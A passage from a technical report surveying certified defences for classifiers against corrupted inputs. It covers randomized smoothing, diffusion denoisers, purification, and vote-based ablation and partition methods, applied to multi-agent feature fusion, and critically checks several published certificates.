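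This is the standard deviation of the noise on each number. If the block has 32 numbers, as in CoPur's smartphone experiment, the noise on that block alone will be about 25 times as long as the block. With 100,000 samples, σ would still have to be 2.9 times the block's length.

In the four-agent example from section 1, the fourth block is (0.7, 0.3) and σ would have to be 3.4, although no number in the clean vector h exceeds 0.7. With this much noise, even the best possible classifier for distinguishing h from its opposite, −h, would be right on only about 64% of noisy copies, so a unanimous vote on both would be impossible.

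Redundancy doesn't solve the method's problem. Two inputs with different answers cannot both have a certified radius of more than half the distance between them. If M agents hold identical blocks of length L, the inputs h and −h are 2L√M apart, so their radii cannot both exceed L√M. To certify both inputs against an attack that moves one block by 11L, the method therefore needs more than 121 identical agents, whereas a fusion centre that takes the median needs three.

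In the tests of CoPur, the smoothing baseline had about the same robust accuracy under the flipping attack as no defence. Liu and colleagues also ran a targeted attack through the last ExtraSensory agent while the audio was missing. The undefended system scored 38.3%, smoothing 50.5% and CoPur 79.1%. The noise therefore helped somewhat against that attack, but smoothing gave no certificate for changes of this size.

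Smoothing as it stands has no guarantee when features are missing, as Liu and colleagues conclude, because a missing block has no received value from which to measure a distance. The fusion centre can obtain a guarantee if it fills in the missing block with a fixed block c and knows that the true block is within distance B of c. The filled vector is then within B of the complete clean vector, so a certified radius greater than B at the filled vector proves that the missing values would not have changed the smoothed prediction.

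For instance, if an agent sends 32 numbers between 0 and 1, filling the gap with 0.5 everywhere gives B = 0.5 × √32, or about 2.83. If an adversary may also have changed the other blocks by a total ℓ2 distance of ρ, the radius must exceed √(B² + ρ²). If an agent's last layer limits its outputs, B can be calculated from that limit. For other agents, the largest value seen in training gives only an estimate of B, because later outputs may be larger.

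The fusion centre could instead use a classifier that ignores the missing agent. Smoothing would certify that small changes in the remaining blocks don't change that classifier's answer, but not that the complete vector would have received the same answer. Covering arbitrary changes in a few blocks requires a source of randomness other than Gaussian noise, such as randomly choosing which agents vote.

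### The last step of CoPur's guarantee

Smoothing is much better suited to the vector that comes out of purification. Under the conditions of CoPur's recovery theorems, the purified features R(l̂) lie within Δ of R(l*), the autoencoder's reconstruction of the true features, however large the corruption was. The adversary's unlimited change has become a limited one. Liu and colleagues propose to smooth the fusion centre's classifier so that

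g(R(l̂)) = g(R(l̂) + v) for every v with ‖v‖ ≤ Δ.

Since R(l*) is one of these vectors, g(R(l̂)) = g(R(l*)).

The fusion centre purifies the received features once, adds noise to the result 1,000 times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and computes the certified radius from the vote. If the radius is greater than Δ, the fusion centre can issue the guarantee.

With ten identical agents, of which two are corrupted and one is missing, Δ was 1.26δ, where δ bounds the autoencoder's error on the true features. If all 1,000 copies receive the same vote, certifying the prediction requires σ of about 0.51δ. The noise needed now depends on how well the autoencoder fits and no longer on what the hijacked agents sent. If δ is 0.2, Δ is about 0.25. With σ = 0.25, the classifier then needs a true majority of at least 84%, which about 880 agreeing votes out of 1,000 are enough to establish at a failure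 probability of 0.001.

The guarantee shows that the fusion centre's answer equals the smoothed classifier's answer on R(l*), but not that this answer is correct. It compares two smoothed predictions, and the unsmoothed classifier may disagree with both.

Proving agreement with the smoothed prediction on the true vector l* itself requires a radius of at least Δ + δ, which is 2.26δ in this example. With δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.25, the required majority rises from 84% to about 96.5%.

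The 0.1% failure probability applies only to the vote, not to the assumptions behind Δ. If one of those assumptions is false, the guarantee no longer holds, even if all 1,000 copies agree.

### Denoising inside the vote

CoPur's scheme purifies before adding noise. Much of the progress in image smoothing has come from the opposite order, which is to add noise, remove it, and then classify. The denoising step helps because ordinary classifiers fail on noisy inputs. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report that with σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, smoothing a network trained only on clean images gave a certified accuracy of 8.4% at radius 0, which is worse than guessing. A network trained on noisy images reached 63.4%. On ImageNet the figures were 0.4% and 56.5%.

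*Denoised smoothing*, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids retraining the classifier. It places a denoiser in front of it, so the base classifier becomes

f(x + ε) = f_cls(denoise(x + ε)),

where f_cls is an ordinary image classifier. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. Such a model has learned to remove Gaussian noise in order to generate images, which is very nearly the task that smoothing sets. A single denoising step is enough for each noisy copy, so the program doesn't have to run the whole image-generation process.

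The certificate needs no assumption about the denoiser, because the theorem holds for any rule that turns a noisy input into an answer, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. If the denoiser blurs the image or adds false details, the answers for the noisy copies will vary more, so p will fall and the certified radius will shrink. This can severely reduce certified accuracy, but the certificates remain valid. They also hold when the adversary knows the denoiser completely, because the proof allows for the worst base classifier with the observed p.

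CoPur's theorems depend on the quality of the autoencoder, but they cover corruptions of unlimited size. We could also run CoPur's purifier on each noisy copy before classifying it and taking the vote. The smoothing theorem would still hold, but it would cover only small ℓ2 changes to the received vector. The purifier would also work badly on these copies, because it relies on most blocks being untouched and Gaussian noise alters every block. At three seconds per purification, 1,000 noisy copies would take 50 minutes.

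### Certified accuracy with diffusion denoisers

One noise level σ rarely suits every input. An image near the boundary between two classes may be classified correctly only under a little noise, while one far from the boundary could get a larger certified radius with more noise. Choosing σ separately for each input could therefore help, but the original proof would no longer hold, because the adversary's change to the input might also change σ.

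In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) prove that the certificate remains valid if the noise level σ is constant throughout the certified ball. Their proof uses the fact that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. To check that σ is constant, they use a smoothed classifier to select σ and certify that selection within a radius R_σ. A second smoothed classifier uses the selected σ to predict the label, which they certify within a radius R_c. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two.

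Both votes can fail, so each gets half of the permitted failure probability. With 10,000 unanimous samples, this lowers the ceiling only slightly, from about 3.20σ to 3.17σ. The proof also holds with a different classifier for each noise level, because the choice cannot change inside the ball. Sun and colleagues also verified their theorems with Lean, a proof-checking program.

To train the network that chooses σ, they computed each training image's certified radius at several noise levels, using 100 samples per level. For an image with radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 at three levels, a wrong choice loses the whole certificate, but with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 it reduces the radius by only 0.1. The training labels therefore give each noise level a weight that grows with its radius.

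The following tables show their results as certified accuracy in per cent, with 10,000 samples per vote and a total failure probability of 0.001. The fixed-noise rows use the diffusion denoisers and classifiers of Carlini and colleagues without further training. Multiscale, by Jeong and Shin, also varies the noise, but always picks the largest level at which it can certify the input. Both methods that vary the noise include some further training.

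| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise, σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fixed noise, σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| Fixed noise, σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Multiscale | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| Dual smoothing | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 6.7 |

| ImageNet, ℓ2 radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
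|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed noise, σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The zeros occur because the number of samples limits the certified radius. Even when all 10,000 samples are assigned the same class, the radius cannot exceed 3.20σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 1.6 for σ = 0.5.

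Sun and colleagues emphasise their gains over Multiscale on CIFAR-10, which are 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75 in relative terms, or about six percentage points each. But a fixed-noise model with σ = 0.5 beats dual smoothing at every radius in these tables that the fixed-noise model can certify. Varying the noise mainly helps when one system must certify both small and large radii, and on ImageNet it loses that advantage at radius 2.0, where a fixed σ of 1.0 does better.

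Larger gains have come from better denoisers and classifiers. At radius 0.5 on ImageNet, fixed noise with a diffusion denoiser certifies 64.4% of test images, compared with about 49% for Cohen and colleagues in 2019. But the newer models are large. The denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier has 305 million, and both must process every noisy copy.

### Purifiers tested only by attacks

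A purifier used without a smoothing vote has no such certificate, even if its design comes with a theorem. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, describe a purifier that searches near the received image for an image that a diffusion-type model reconstructs well from a noisy copy. The search also favours images whose neighbours are easy to reconstruct, because an isolated good reconstruction may only reflect an error in the model. The random numbers are fixed in advance, so the same input always gives the same output.

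Their theorem shows that, under assumptions about the shape of the learned model, the result of this search approaches a local peak of the model's probability density as the noise level goes to zero. Images near such a peak are typical of the data, and classifiers tend to do better on them. But the theorem doesn't bound how far an adversary can move the search from one peak to another, and it gives no guarantee about the label.

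The evidence for the defence's robustness therefore comes from testing it against attacks. Hoang and colleagues gave the adversary full knowledge of the purifier and its random numbers. On CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, robust accuracy was 69.08%, compared with 85.68% on clean images. The best diffusion purifier in their comparison scored 39.16% under the same type of attack.

An attack on the classifier alone left robust accuracy at 84.17%. With a smaller search radius for the purifier, the gap widened, with robust accuracy at 87.88% when the attack ignored the purifier and 48.17% when it included the purifier. CoPur's targeted test may have overstated robustness for the same reason.

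Hoang and colleagues describe their evaluation as a reliable lower bound on accuracy under attack. Their attack is stronger than one that must guess the random numbers, but it approximates the purifier's gradient as if the purifier left its input unchanged. A better attack is therefore probably possible, and it could lower the measured accuracy.

PurSAMERE was also tested against ℓ2 changes of length 1, which allows a comparison with smoothing on the same threat set. Its robust accuracy was 63.9% on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while the diffusion denoiser with σ = 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 28.6% at that radius. The systems differ, so the true worst-case accuracy of either one need not lie between these numbers, but the gap gives an idea of how much accuracy is currently lost by requiring a proof.

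Placing PurSAMERE inside a smoothing vote could give valid certificates, but it would require an enormous amount of computation. If the search uses all 232 noise levels of its model, with two gradients per level and four noise samples per gradient, each purification takes 1,856 network evaluations. A vote over 1,000 noisy copies would then take about 1.86 million.

### Does Laplace-Bridged Smoothing keep the guarantee?

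Sampling requires thousands of noisy runs of the network, so researchers have looked for a way to calculate p directly. Lin and colleagues propose *Laplace-Bridged Smoothing*, which replaces those runs with a single run and some algebra. Using a network trained without noise, they report certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 81.1% at radius 0.5 and 75.2% at radius 1.0. On ImageNet the figures are 58.2% and 46.5%. These accuracies are far above those in the tables and would be a great advance if the certificates were valid.

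The method first approximates the network near x by a linear function. Gaussian noise passed through a linear function stays Gaussian, so the method can calculate an approximate mean and spread for the *logits*, the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. It also adds uncertainty about the last layer's weights. It then replaces the resulting distribution over class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family that is easy to sample from. Finally, it draws 100,000 sets of class probabilities from this distribution, counts how often the leading class has the highest probability, applies the Clopper–Pearson bound and inserts the result into σΦ⁻¹(p).

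The confidence bound is correct for the Dirichlet distribution, but the smoothing theorem requires a lower bound on the probability that the *actual* network gives the answer under Gaussian noise, and the method never establishes one. The method's error theorem bounds the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the Gaussian approximation of the logits, up to an unspecified constant, but not the error from treating the network as linear.

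That error could be very large, because the linear approximation is meant for small perturbations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 0.5 × √3,072, or about 28. That is about half the length of the longest possible image, pure white, which has a length of 55.

With σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.0 requires p to be at least Φ(2), or 97.7%. Lin and colleagues' method claims this for the correct class on 75.2% of the test images, but direct sampling with 100,000 noisy copies of each image could establish a probability above 50% for the correct class on only 8.4%. If the true p were 97.7%, that many samples would almost always show a majority for the correct class. If both results come from the same network, as the description of the experiment indicates, the claimed probability must be wrong for at least two thirds of the images.

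Training on noisy images normally improves a smoothed classifier a great deal, but it slightly lowers the certified accuracy of Laplace-Bridged Smoothing. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the logits fitting their approximation less well. The drop also suggests that the method doesn't measure the network's stability under noise, since a method that did should give higher certified accuracy when the network becomes more stable.

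The certificates are therefore not sound for the Gaussian-smoothed classifier, although Lin and colleagues say that their method preserves formal guarantees. The method could still be useful for quickly estimating which inputs are fragile, but they report no attacks on the certified images to show how accurate the estimates are. A sound version would need to subtract a proven bound on the total approximation error from p before computing the radius.

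### What a certificate costs

Standard smoothing usually takes between 10,000 and 100,000 forward passes (runs of the network) per input. In Lin and colleagues' tests with 100,000 samples, this took 9.8 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and about two minutes for an ImageNet image on a powerful data-centre processor. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, even a small network took 690.9 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image. In Sun and colleagues' tests on a high-end graphics card, 10,000 samples took 14.07 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with a diffusion denoiser and 22.58 seconds with dual smoothing.

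Better statistics can reduce this without weakening the proof. A *confidence sequence* is a bound that remains valid no matter when sampling stops, so the program can stop early on easy inputs. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, Voracek's confidence-sequence method took 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.8 for standard sampling. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 40.9%, slightly below the 41.4% of standard sampling.

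Zargarbashi and colleagues save more by weakening the promise. Their method, ProxC, approves an input if a cheap score, such as the classifier's confidence on one noisy copy, exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using a collection of clean, unlabelled inputs, so that on average at most a share α of future inputs will be approved even though an attack has flipped the prediction. The smoothing bound carries this promise over from clean inputs to attacked ones. In one version, to promise 5% for attacks of length 0.14 with σ = 0.5, the error rate on noisy clean inputs must stay below

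Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5) ≈ 2.7%.

On ImageNet at this small radius, standard smoothing certified 70.06% of inputs with 2,000 passes each. ProxC approved 56.11% with 51 passes each, using 50 of them to find the predicted label. When it also ran the full certificate on the inputs it had rejected, it approved 72.35% with an average of 829 passes.

The 5% is an average over inputs and possible calibration sets, so it does not guarantee anything about a particular input. It also depends on the clean inputs resembling those used to set the threshold. A fraudster who can choose which payments to submit could look for the kind the proxy wrongly approves. For a fusion centre that uses CoPur, the standard vote may be practical anyway, because the purifier runs once and only the small classifier has to run 1,000 times.

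### High dimension

The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula σΦ⁻¹(p), and high dimension alone need not hurt an ℓ2 certificate. If we replace each pixel of an image with four identical copies, a classifier can average them and halve the noise. ImageNet images are much larger than those in CIFAR-10, and with σ = 0.5 the diffusion method certifies 52.4% of them at radius 1.0, compared with 28.6% on CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet has a thousand classes instead of ten.

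Certification becomes difficult when the adversary may change every number by a fixed amount. A change of size t in each of d numbers has an ℓ2 length of t√d, so an ℓ2 radius R covers ℓ∞ changes only up to R/√d. For CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 length of 1.74. Dual smoothing certifies 8.8% of the test images at radius 1.75. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so the same limit corresponds to a length of about 12.2. Certifying that radius with 10,000 samples would require σ to be at least 3.8, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

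Part of this loss comes from covering a cube with a ball, most of which lies outside the cube. Other kinds of noise and calculations can produce ℓ∞ certificates directly, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that theoretical limits keep these certified radii small too.

Feature vectors usually have far fewer dimensions than images. For CoPur's 320 smartphone features, √d is about 18, so a radius of 1 covers a change of up to 0.056 in every feature at once. Whether that is a large change depends on the scale of the features, which the agents' own networks determine. Multiplying all features and σ by ten also multiplies the certified radius by ten, without making the system any safer. A radius in feature space therefore means little without a comparison to the distances between clean vectors or, in CoPur's case, to Δ.

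## Voting over subsets of features

A fusion centre can also make many predictions, each from a small part of the feature vector, and return the most common answer. A hijacked agent influences only the predictions that use its block, however large its false values are. The voting certificate limits the number of votes an adversary can reach, rather than the size of the change in the features as Gaussian smoothing does, so it fits the block-sparse threat set from section 1. Voting also needs neither an autoencoder nor any assumption about what clean features look like.

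### Randomised ablation

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, developed such a certificate for images. Their method keeps k of the d features, chosen at random, and replaces the rest with a symbol for "no information". A base classifier trained on such inputs predicts a class from the features that were kept. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier predicts for the largest share of all possible subsets of k features.

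Suppose an adversary changes r features. The probability that a random choice of k features includes at least one of them is

t = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k),

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the choice includes none of them, the base classifier receives exactly the same input as before the attack and gives the same answer. The attack can therefore change at most a share t of the votes. If the leading class has a share p, it keeps at least p − t, so the answer cannot change as long as

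p > 1/2 + t.

With more than two classes, it is also enough for p to exceed the runner-up's share by more than 2t. The proof works in both directions, so if at most r of the received features are false, a certificate at the received vector means the clean vector would have produced the same answer.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, Levine and Feizi got their best certificates by keeping 45 pixels per vote. Eight changed pixels then affect 37.8% of the votes, so the leading class needs more than 87.8% for a certificate. Twelve changed pixels would affect more than half the votes, so even a unanimous vote could not be certified.

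A program can't try every choice of 45 pixels, so it estimates p by sampling, as in Gaussian smoothing. Levine and Feizi used 10,000 samples for the bound and allowed a 5% chance of error. They report the *median certificate*, the largest r for which at least half of all test images are classified correctly and certified.

| Pixels kept, out of 784 | Accuracy | Median certificate, in pixels |
|---|---|---|
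| 5 | 32.3% | none |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
| 70 | 98.2% | 6 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 |

The base classifier is often wrong when it sees very few pixels and nearly always right when it sees many, but seeing more pixels also means that each changed pixel affects more votes. On ImageNet, keeping 1,000 of 50,176 pixels gave a median certificate of 16 pixels and an accuracy of 61.0%, compared with 76.2% for an undefended network. On MNIST, an attack on 275 of the images needed a median of 31 changed pixels to succeed, almost four times the certified number.

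Telling the classifier which features are absent makes a large difference. An earlier method by Lee and colleagues replaced the dropped pixels with random colours, so the classifier couldn't tell real pixels from false ones. Its median certificate on ImageNet covered only one colour channel of one pixel. Levine and Feizi calculate that, for images of this size with about a tenth of the values kept, marking the dropped pixels leaves about 116,000 bits of information about the original, compared with about 51,000 for random replacement.

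### Ten agents, four at a time

The ablation baseline in the CoPur tests kept four of ten agents for the smartphone data and two of four for NUS-WIDE. Liu and colleagues report no certificates for it, so the following figures were calculated for this report from Levine and Feizi's formula.

With ten agents and groups of four, one corrupted agent appears in 40% of the groups, so a certificate requires more than 90% of the votes. With two corrupted agents, two thirds of the groups contain at least one of them, so no prediction can be certified. With four agents and groups of two, a single corrupted agent appears in half of the groups, so the baseline could not have certified any prediction on NUS-WIDE, even with a perfect classifier.

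Smaller groups would allow more corrupted agents. The table gives the share of votes that the leading class must exceed with ten agents.

| Blocks kept | One corrupted | Two corrupted | Three corrupted | Four corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 70% | 87.8% | impossible | impossible |
| 3 | 80% | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 4 | 90% | impossible | impossible | impossible |
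| 5 | impossible | impossible | impossible | impossible |

If the fusion centre draws its groups only from the blocks that arrived, missing agents increase the share of groups that contain a corrupted agent. One corrupted agent is in 44% of the groups of four when nine blocks are left, and in half of them when eight are left, which makes a certificate impossible. CoPur's smartphone tests included this case, with one agent sending false values and two sending nothing.

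The fusion centre has to choose whole blocks rather than individual numbers. If each of the ten agents sends 32 numbers, one hijacked agent corrupts 32 of the 320. Seven numbers chosen at random would more likely than not include a false one, so the classifier could use at most six.

There are only 210 groups of four, so the fusion centre can evaluate all of them. This removes the sampling error and allows a sharper test. For each agent, the centre counts the votes for "sitting" among the 126 groups that exclude that agent. If the count is above 105 for every agent, no single agent can change the result. Suppose that 180 groups vote for "sitting" and the 30 dissenting votes are spread evenly over the agents. Each agent is then absent from 18 dissenting groups, which leaves 108 votes for "sitting" that the agent cannot affect. The prediction is therefore certified, although only 85.7% of the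 groups agree.

In the *Supplemental Material for CoPur*, Liu and colleagues also note that it is unclear how to represent an absent block for data other than images. They used zeros, which a real agent might also send. Levine and Feizi instead used two channels per pixel, encoding a value s as (s, 1 − s) and an absent pixel as (0, 0). When they marked absent pixels with the average colour instead, the median certificate fell from 8 to 7 pixels on MNIST and stayed at 7 on CIFAR-10. A poor marker lowers accuracy but doesn't invalidate the certificate, because the proof works for any base classifier.

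### Giving each voter its own features

If no two submodels in a voting ensemble share a feature, each corrupted feature can change only one vote. In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) use this principle to build a defence called *feature partition aggregation*. They divide the features into T separate sets, train one submodel on each set, and combine the submodels' predictions by voting.

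A corrupted submodel can do the most damage by switching its vote from the leading class to the runner-up, which shrinks the gap between them by two votes. The certificate is therefore half the gap, rounded down, after subtracting one from the gap if the tie-breaking rule favours the runner-up. The result involves no random sampling and no chance of error.

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared their method with a version of randomised ablation that Jia and colleagues had improved with a tighter analysis. The Weather dataset contains temperature records with 128 features, and a prediction counts as correct if it is within 3 °C of the true value. The Ames dataset contains house prices, and a prediction must be within 15% of the true price.

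| Dataset | Median certificate, partition | Median certificate, ablation | Accuracy, partition | Accuracy, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 pixels | 10 pixels | 62.4% | 64.7% |
| MNIST | 12 pixels | 10 pixels | 87.2% | 93.1% |
| Weather | 4 features | 1 feature | 76.1% | 75.2% |
| Ames | 3 features | 1 feature | 65.5% | 67.2% |

When both methods are set to give a median certificate of 10 pixels on CIFAR-10, the partition method is more accurate, at 75.0% against 64.7% for ablation. On Weather and Ames, the partition method used decision trees, which do not work well with randomly ablated inputs, while ablation used linear models. But Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the partition method also had larger median certificates and better accuracy when restricted to linear models.

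The partition method is also much faster at prediction time because it runs each submodel once, while the improved ablation method evaluates 100,000 inputs for each certificate. On CIFAR-10, certification took 7.3 milliseconds with 115 submodels, compared with 5.4 seconds for ablation. On Weather, the partition method was about 3,100 times faster. But training the 115 CIFAR-10 submodels took about ten times as long as training the ablation model.

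The figures for CIFAR-10 and MNIST use a second round of voting. After the first round finds the two leading classes, every submodel votes for whichever of the two it scores higher, so submodels that first chose another class still count towards the result. This raised the median certificate from 11 to 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST. The second round makes no difference when there are only two classes, such as "sitting" and "not sitting".

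The certificate also covers corruption during training, which CoPur and randomised ablation do not. Each submodel learns only from its own features and the labels, so a sensor that sends false values in every training example and again at prediction time can still change only one vote. The basic theorem assumes that the training labels are correct.

This protection would be useful in vertical federated learning, but it depends on training the submodels separately. In the usual joint training, the server sends each company gradients that depend on every company's features, so one company's false data could affect all the others' networks.

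Voting cannot help a bank that buys features from a single payment service. With two voters, the gap is at most two votes, and one corrupted vote can reduce it to zero. The bank could break ties in favour of its own vote, but then the payment service's vote would never change the result.

### When some voters are missing

The same counting extends to voters that send nothing. If an agent that would have voted for the leading class is missing, the leader loses a vote but its rival gains none. The gap shrinks by one instead of two. Suppose each agent votes once, with q agents corrupted and m missing. The leader of the complete, clean vote is certain to stay ahead if

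clean gap > 2q + m.

If the gap equals 2q + m exactly, the result may depend on the tie-breaking rule.

For example, ten agents would vote 8 to 2 for "sitting", a gap of 6. If two of the agents that favour "sitting" are corrupted and a third is missing, the result is 5 to 4, so "sitting" still wins. If three are corrupted and none are missing, the result may be a 5 to 5 tie.

A unanimous vote of M agents has a gap of M, so the condition becomes M > 2q + m. CoPur's recovery theorem has the same limit when all agents send identical features. For real agents, the voting condition is much easier to check than CoPur's, because it only requires counting votes.

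The fusion centre has only the received votes, but the rule also lets it reason from them back to the clean vote. The gap in the complete clean vote can differ from the received gap by at most two for each corrupted agent and one for each missing agent. If the *received* gap exceeds 2q + m, the complete clean vote must therefore have the same winner.

With two corrupted agents and one missing, the fusion centre can certify a result only if the received gap is more than 5. A vote of 8 to 1 is enough, but the 5 to 4 result in the example is correct and not certified. Because the attack may have narrowed the received gap, the clean gap must exceed 4q + 2m to guarantee a certificate whatever the corrupted agents do. That threshold is 10 here, which ten agents cannot exceed even when they are unanimous. For one corrupted and one missing agent it is 6, so a clean vote of 9 to 1 is enough.

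These conditions guarantee the answer that all ten agents would have given. A received gap above 2q is sufficient if the fusion centre only needs the answer that the responding agents would have given honestly.

A voting scheme can use reputation to give less weight to agents that have lied before. Dhasade and colleagues reject one such scheme because, in their setting, different participants may be malicious for each query. The vote-gap rule avoids this problem because it limits only the number of false voters, whoever they are.

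A certificate doesn't identify the false voters either. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) measures how much each feature contributed to a vote over random subsets. It reuses the vote's existing predictions, so it requires little extra computation. Wang and Jia also prove a guarantee against attacks that try to leave the explanation unchanged. The method could help a fusion centre decide which sensor to inspect, but it does not increase the number of corrupted features that the vote can withstand.

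### Separate samples for each modality

Some adversaries alter a small part of every sensor's data instead of taking over a few sensors completely. In *MMCert*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) study this threat for models that combine several *modalities*, or types of input, such as video and audio. Their adversary can modify, add or delete up to r₁ elements of the first modality, r₂ of the second, and so on. An element may be a pixel, a video frame or an audio frame.

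MMCert draws a fixed number of elements from each modality, predicts a class, repeats this with new samples and takes a vote. Ordinary ablation draws from a single list of all the elements, so a much larger modality dominates the sample. In RAVDESS, a collection of recordings for emotion recognition, an input has 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames. MMCert drew 5 video frames and 1,000 audio frames, while the ablation baseline drew 3,000 frames from the combined list, about four of them video on average.

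When the adversary could modify eight frames in each modality, MMCert certified more than 40% of the test inputs and ablation certified none. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to MMCert's adjustable sampling rates and to the stable number of elements it samples from each modality. The formulas support the first explanation but also show a problem with the comparison.

The changed frames reach about 39% of MMCert's samples and 46% of ablation's. If all other votes go to the runner-up, the leading class therefore needs about 89% of the vote in MMCert and about 96% in ablation. Both methods used 100 samples, with an error probability of 0.1%. Even if all 100 agree, the share that can be proven is at most 93.3%. The ablation baseline would therefore have scored 0% even with a perfect classifier. A thousand agreeing samples would be enough for a certificate.

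MMCert has the same limit. Its certified accuracy falls to zero when the adversary can modify ten frames in each modality, but stays above 40% when the adversary can only add ten frames to each and above 60% when it can only delete ten from each. Deletion is less harmful because it introduces no false values.

These certificates do not cover a microphone that is switched off or completely hijacked, because they rely on some audio samples being unaffected by the attack. If an adversary may control whole sensors, the fusion centre must treat each sensor as a single element and vote over groups of sensors.

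Large models that combine images and text are even harder to certify. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, notes that existing certificates apply most naturally to individual parts, such as an image encoder. It calls certifying the whole process, from combining the modalities to generating text, an open challenge.

### Masking words and filling them in again

Ablation normally requires a classifier trained on incomplete inputs. *MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) avoids this for text by filling the gaps before classification. It makes several copies of a text, masks random words in each, and uses a language model to replace the masked words. An ordinary classifier labels the completed copies, and the method takes a vote over the labels. This combines purification with voting, and the language model has the same function as the diffusion denoiser in image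 smoothing.

The certificate covers every text of the same length that differs from the original in at most a given number of words. It does not cover inserted or deleted words. The proof assumes that the language model always fills the same gaps in the same way, but does not require it to fill them well. If the unmasked words are unchanged, the completed text is the same before and after the attack, so the argument for ablation applies.

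Gietz and Kalita use a refined condition from RanMASK, an earlier defence that masks words without replacing them. Among the votes that the adversary can reach, only those for the leading class can be taken away from it. If β is the leading class's share of these votes, the condition becomes

p − βt > 1/2.

This is valid if β is known, but β depends on which words the adversary changes. Gietz and Kalita replace β with p, the leading class's share of all votes. An adversary can choose words for which β is higher than p, so the result is an estimate and not a proof.

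This can fail with the ten agents from the ablation example. Suppose again that 180 of the 210 groups vote for "sitting", but that the first agent is absent from all 30 dissenting groups. With β = p, the calculation gives 0.857 − 0.857 × 0.4 = 0.514, which is above one half, so the prediction appears to be certified. The first agent belongs to 84 groups, all of which vote for "sitting". If a hijacker changes those votes, only 96 of the 210 groups still vote for "sitting", and it loses.

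Gietz and Kalita also report certificates larger than the stated condition allows. On AG News, a set of short news texts, their median certificate is one word when they mask between 10% and 50% of the text, and two words at 60% and 70%. But at a masking rate of 30%, a changed word remains visible in 70% of the copies, so even a unanimous vote gives 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, well below one half. By the same calculation, the condition allows no changed words at masking rates up to 50%, and at most one at 60% and 70%. Every reported figure is therefore at least one too high. They may have counted the first number of changes for which the certificate fails.

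MaskPure's main results come from attacks, not certificates. With 30% of words masked and 11 copies, its robust accuracy on AG News was 87.8% under DeepWordBug, an attack that alters characters, compared with 77.1% for RanMASK and 37.1% for the undefended classifier.

Part of this robustness may come from hiding information from the attack. One version of MaskPure outputs each class's share of the votes, and another outputs only the winner. Both choose the winner in the same way, but robust accuracy was 79.2% for the first and 87.8% for the second. The attack uses changes in the output scores to find damaging edits. When every score is 0 or 1, the attack has very little to guide its search, although damaging edits may still exist. Gietz and Kalita call for attacks better suited to majority votes.

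### What small voters cannot see

All these methods give each voter only part of the input, which lowers accuracy when the answer depends on a combination of features. For example, a payment may be suspicious because the card and the customer's phone are in different cities. A voter given only one of the two locations cannot detect the mismatch.

In a vote over groups of four agents out of ten, only 13% of the groups include both the card and the phone. Larger groups would help, but a certificate for even one corrupted agent requires each group to contain fewer than half the agents, so any particular pair appears in fewer than a quarter of the groups. The other voters must guess or rely on weaker clues, so the vote is unlikely to be both correct and nearly unanimous.

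With feature partition aggregation, the two locations are useful together only if the same submodel receives both. But putting two agents in one submodel reduces the number of voters. Ten agents in five pairs give a gap of at most five votes, so the vote can tolerate at most two corrupted agents, compared with four when each agent votes alone. Hammoudeh and Lowd also considered overlapping feature sets, for which finding the exact certificate is NP-hard in general. In some tests these did slightly better than random partitions, but they often did worse than well-chosen partitions.

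For images, spreading each submodel's pixels evenly over the picture is enough, because neighbouring pixels contain much the same information. This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 15.6 percentage points compared with random partitions. For the unordered features in the Weather and Ames datasets, no deliberate arrangement was consistently better than a random one. Phone sensors are more like these unordered features, except that people may know which sensors belong together.

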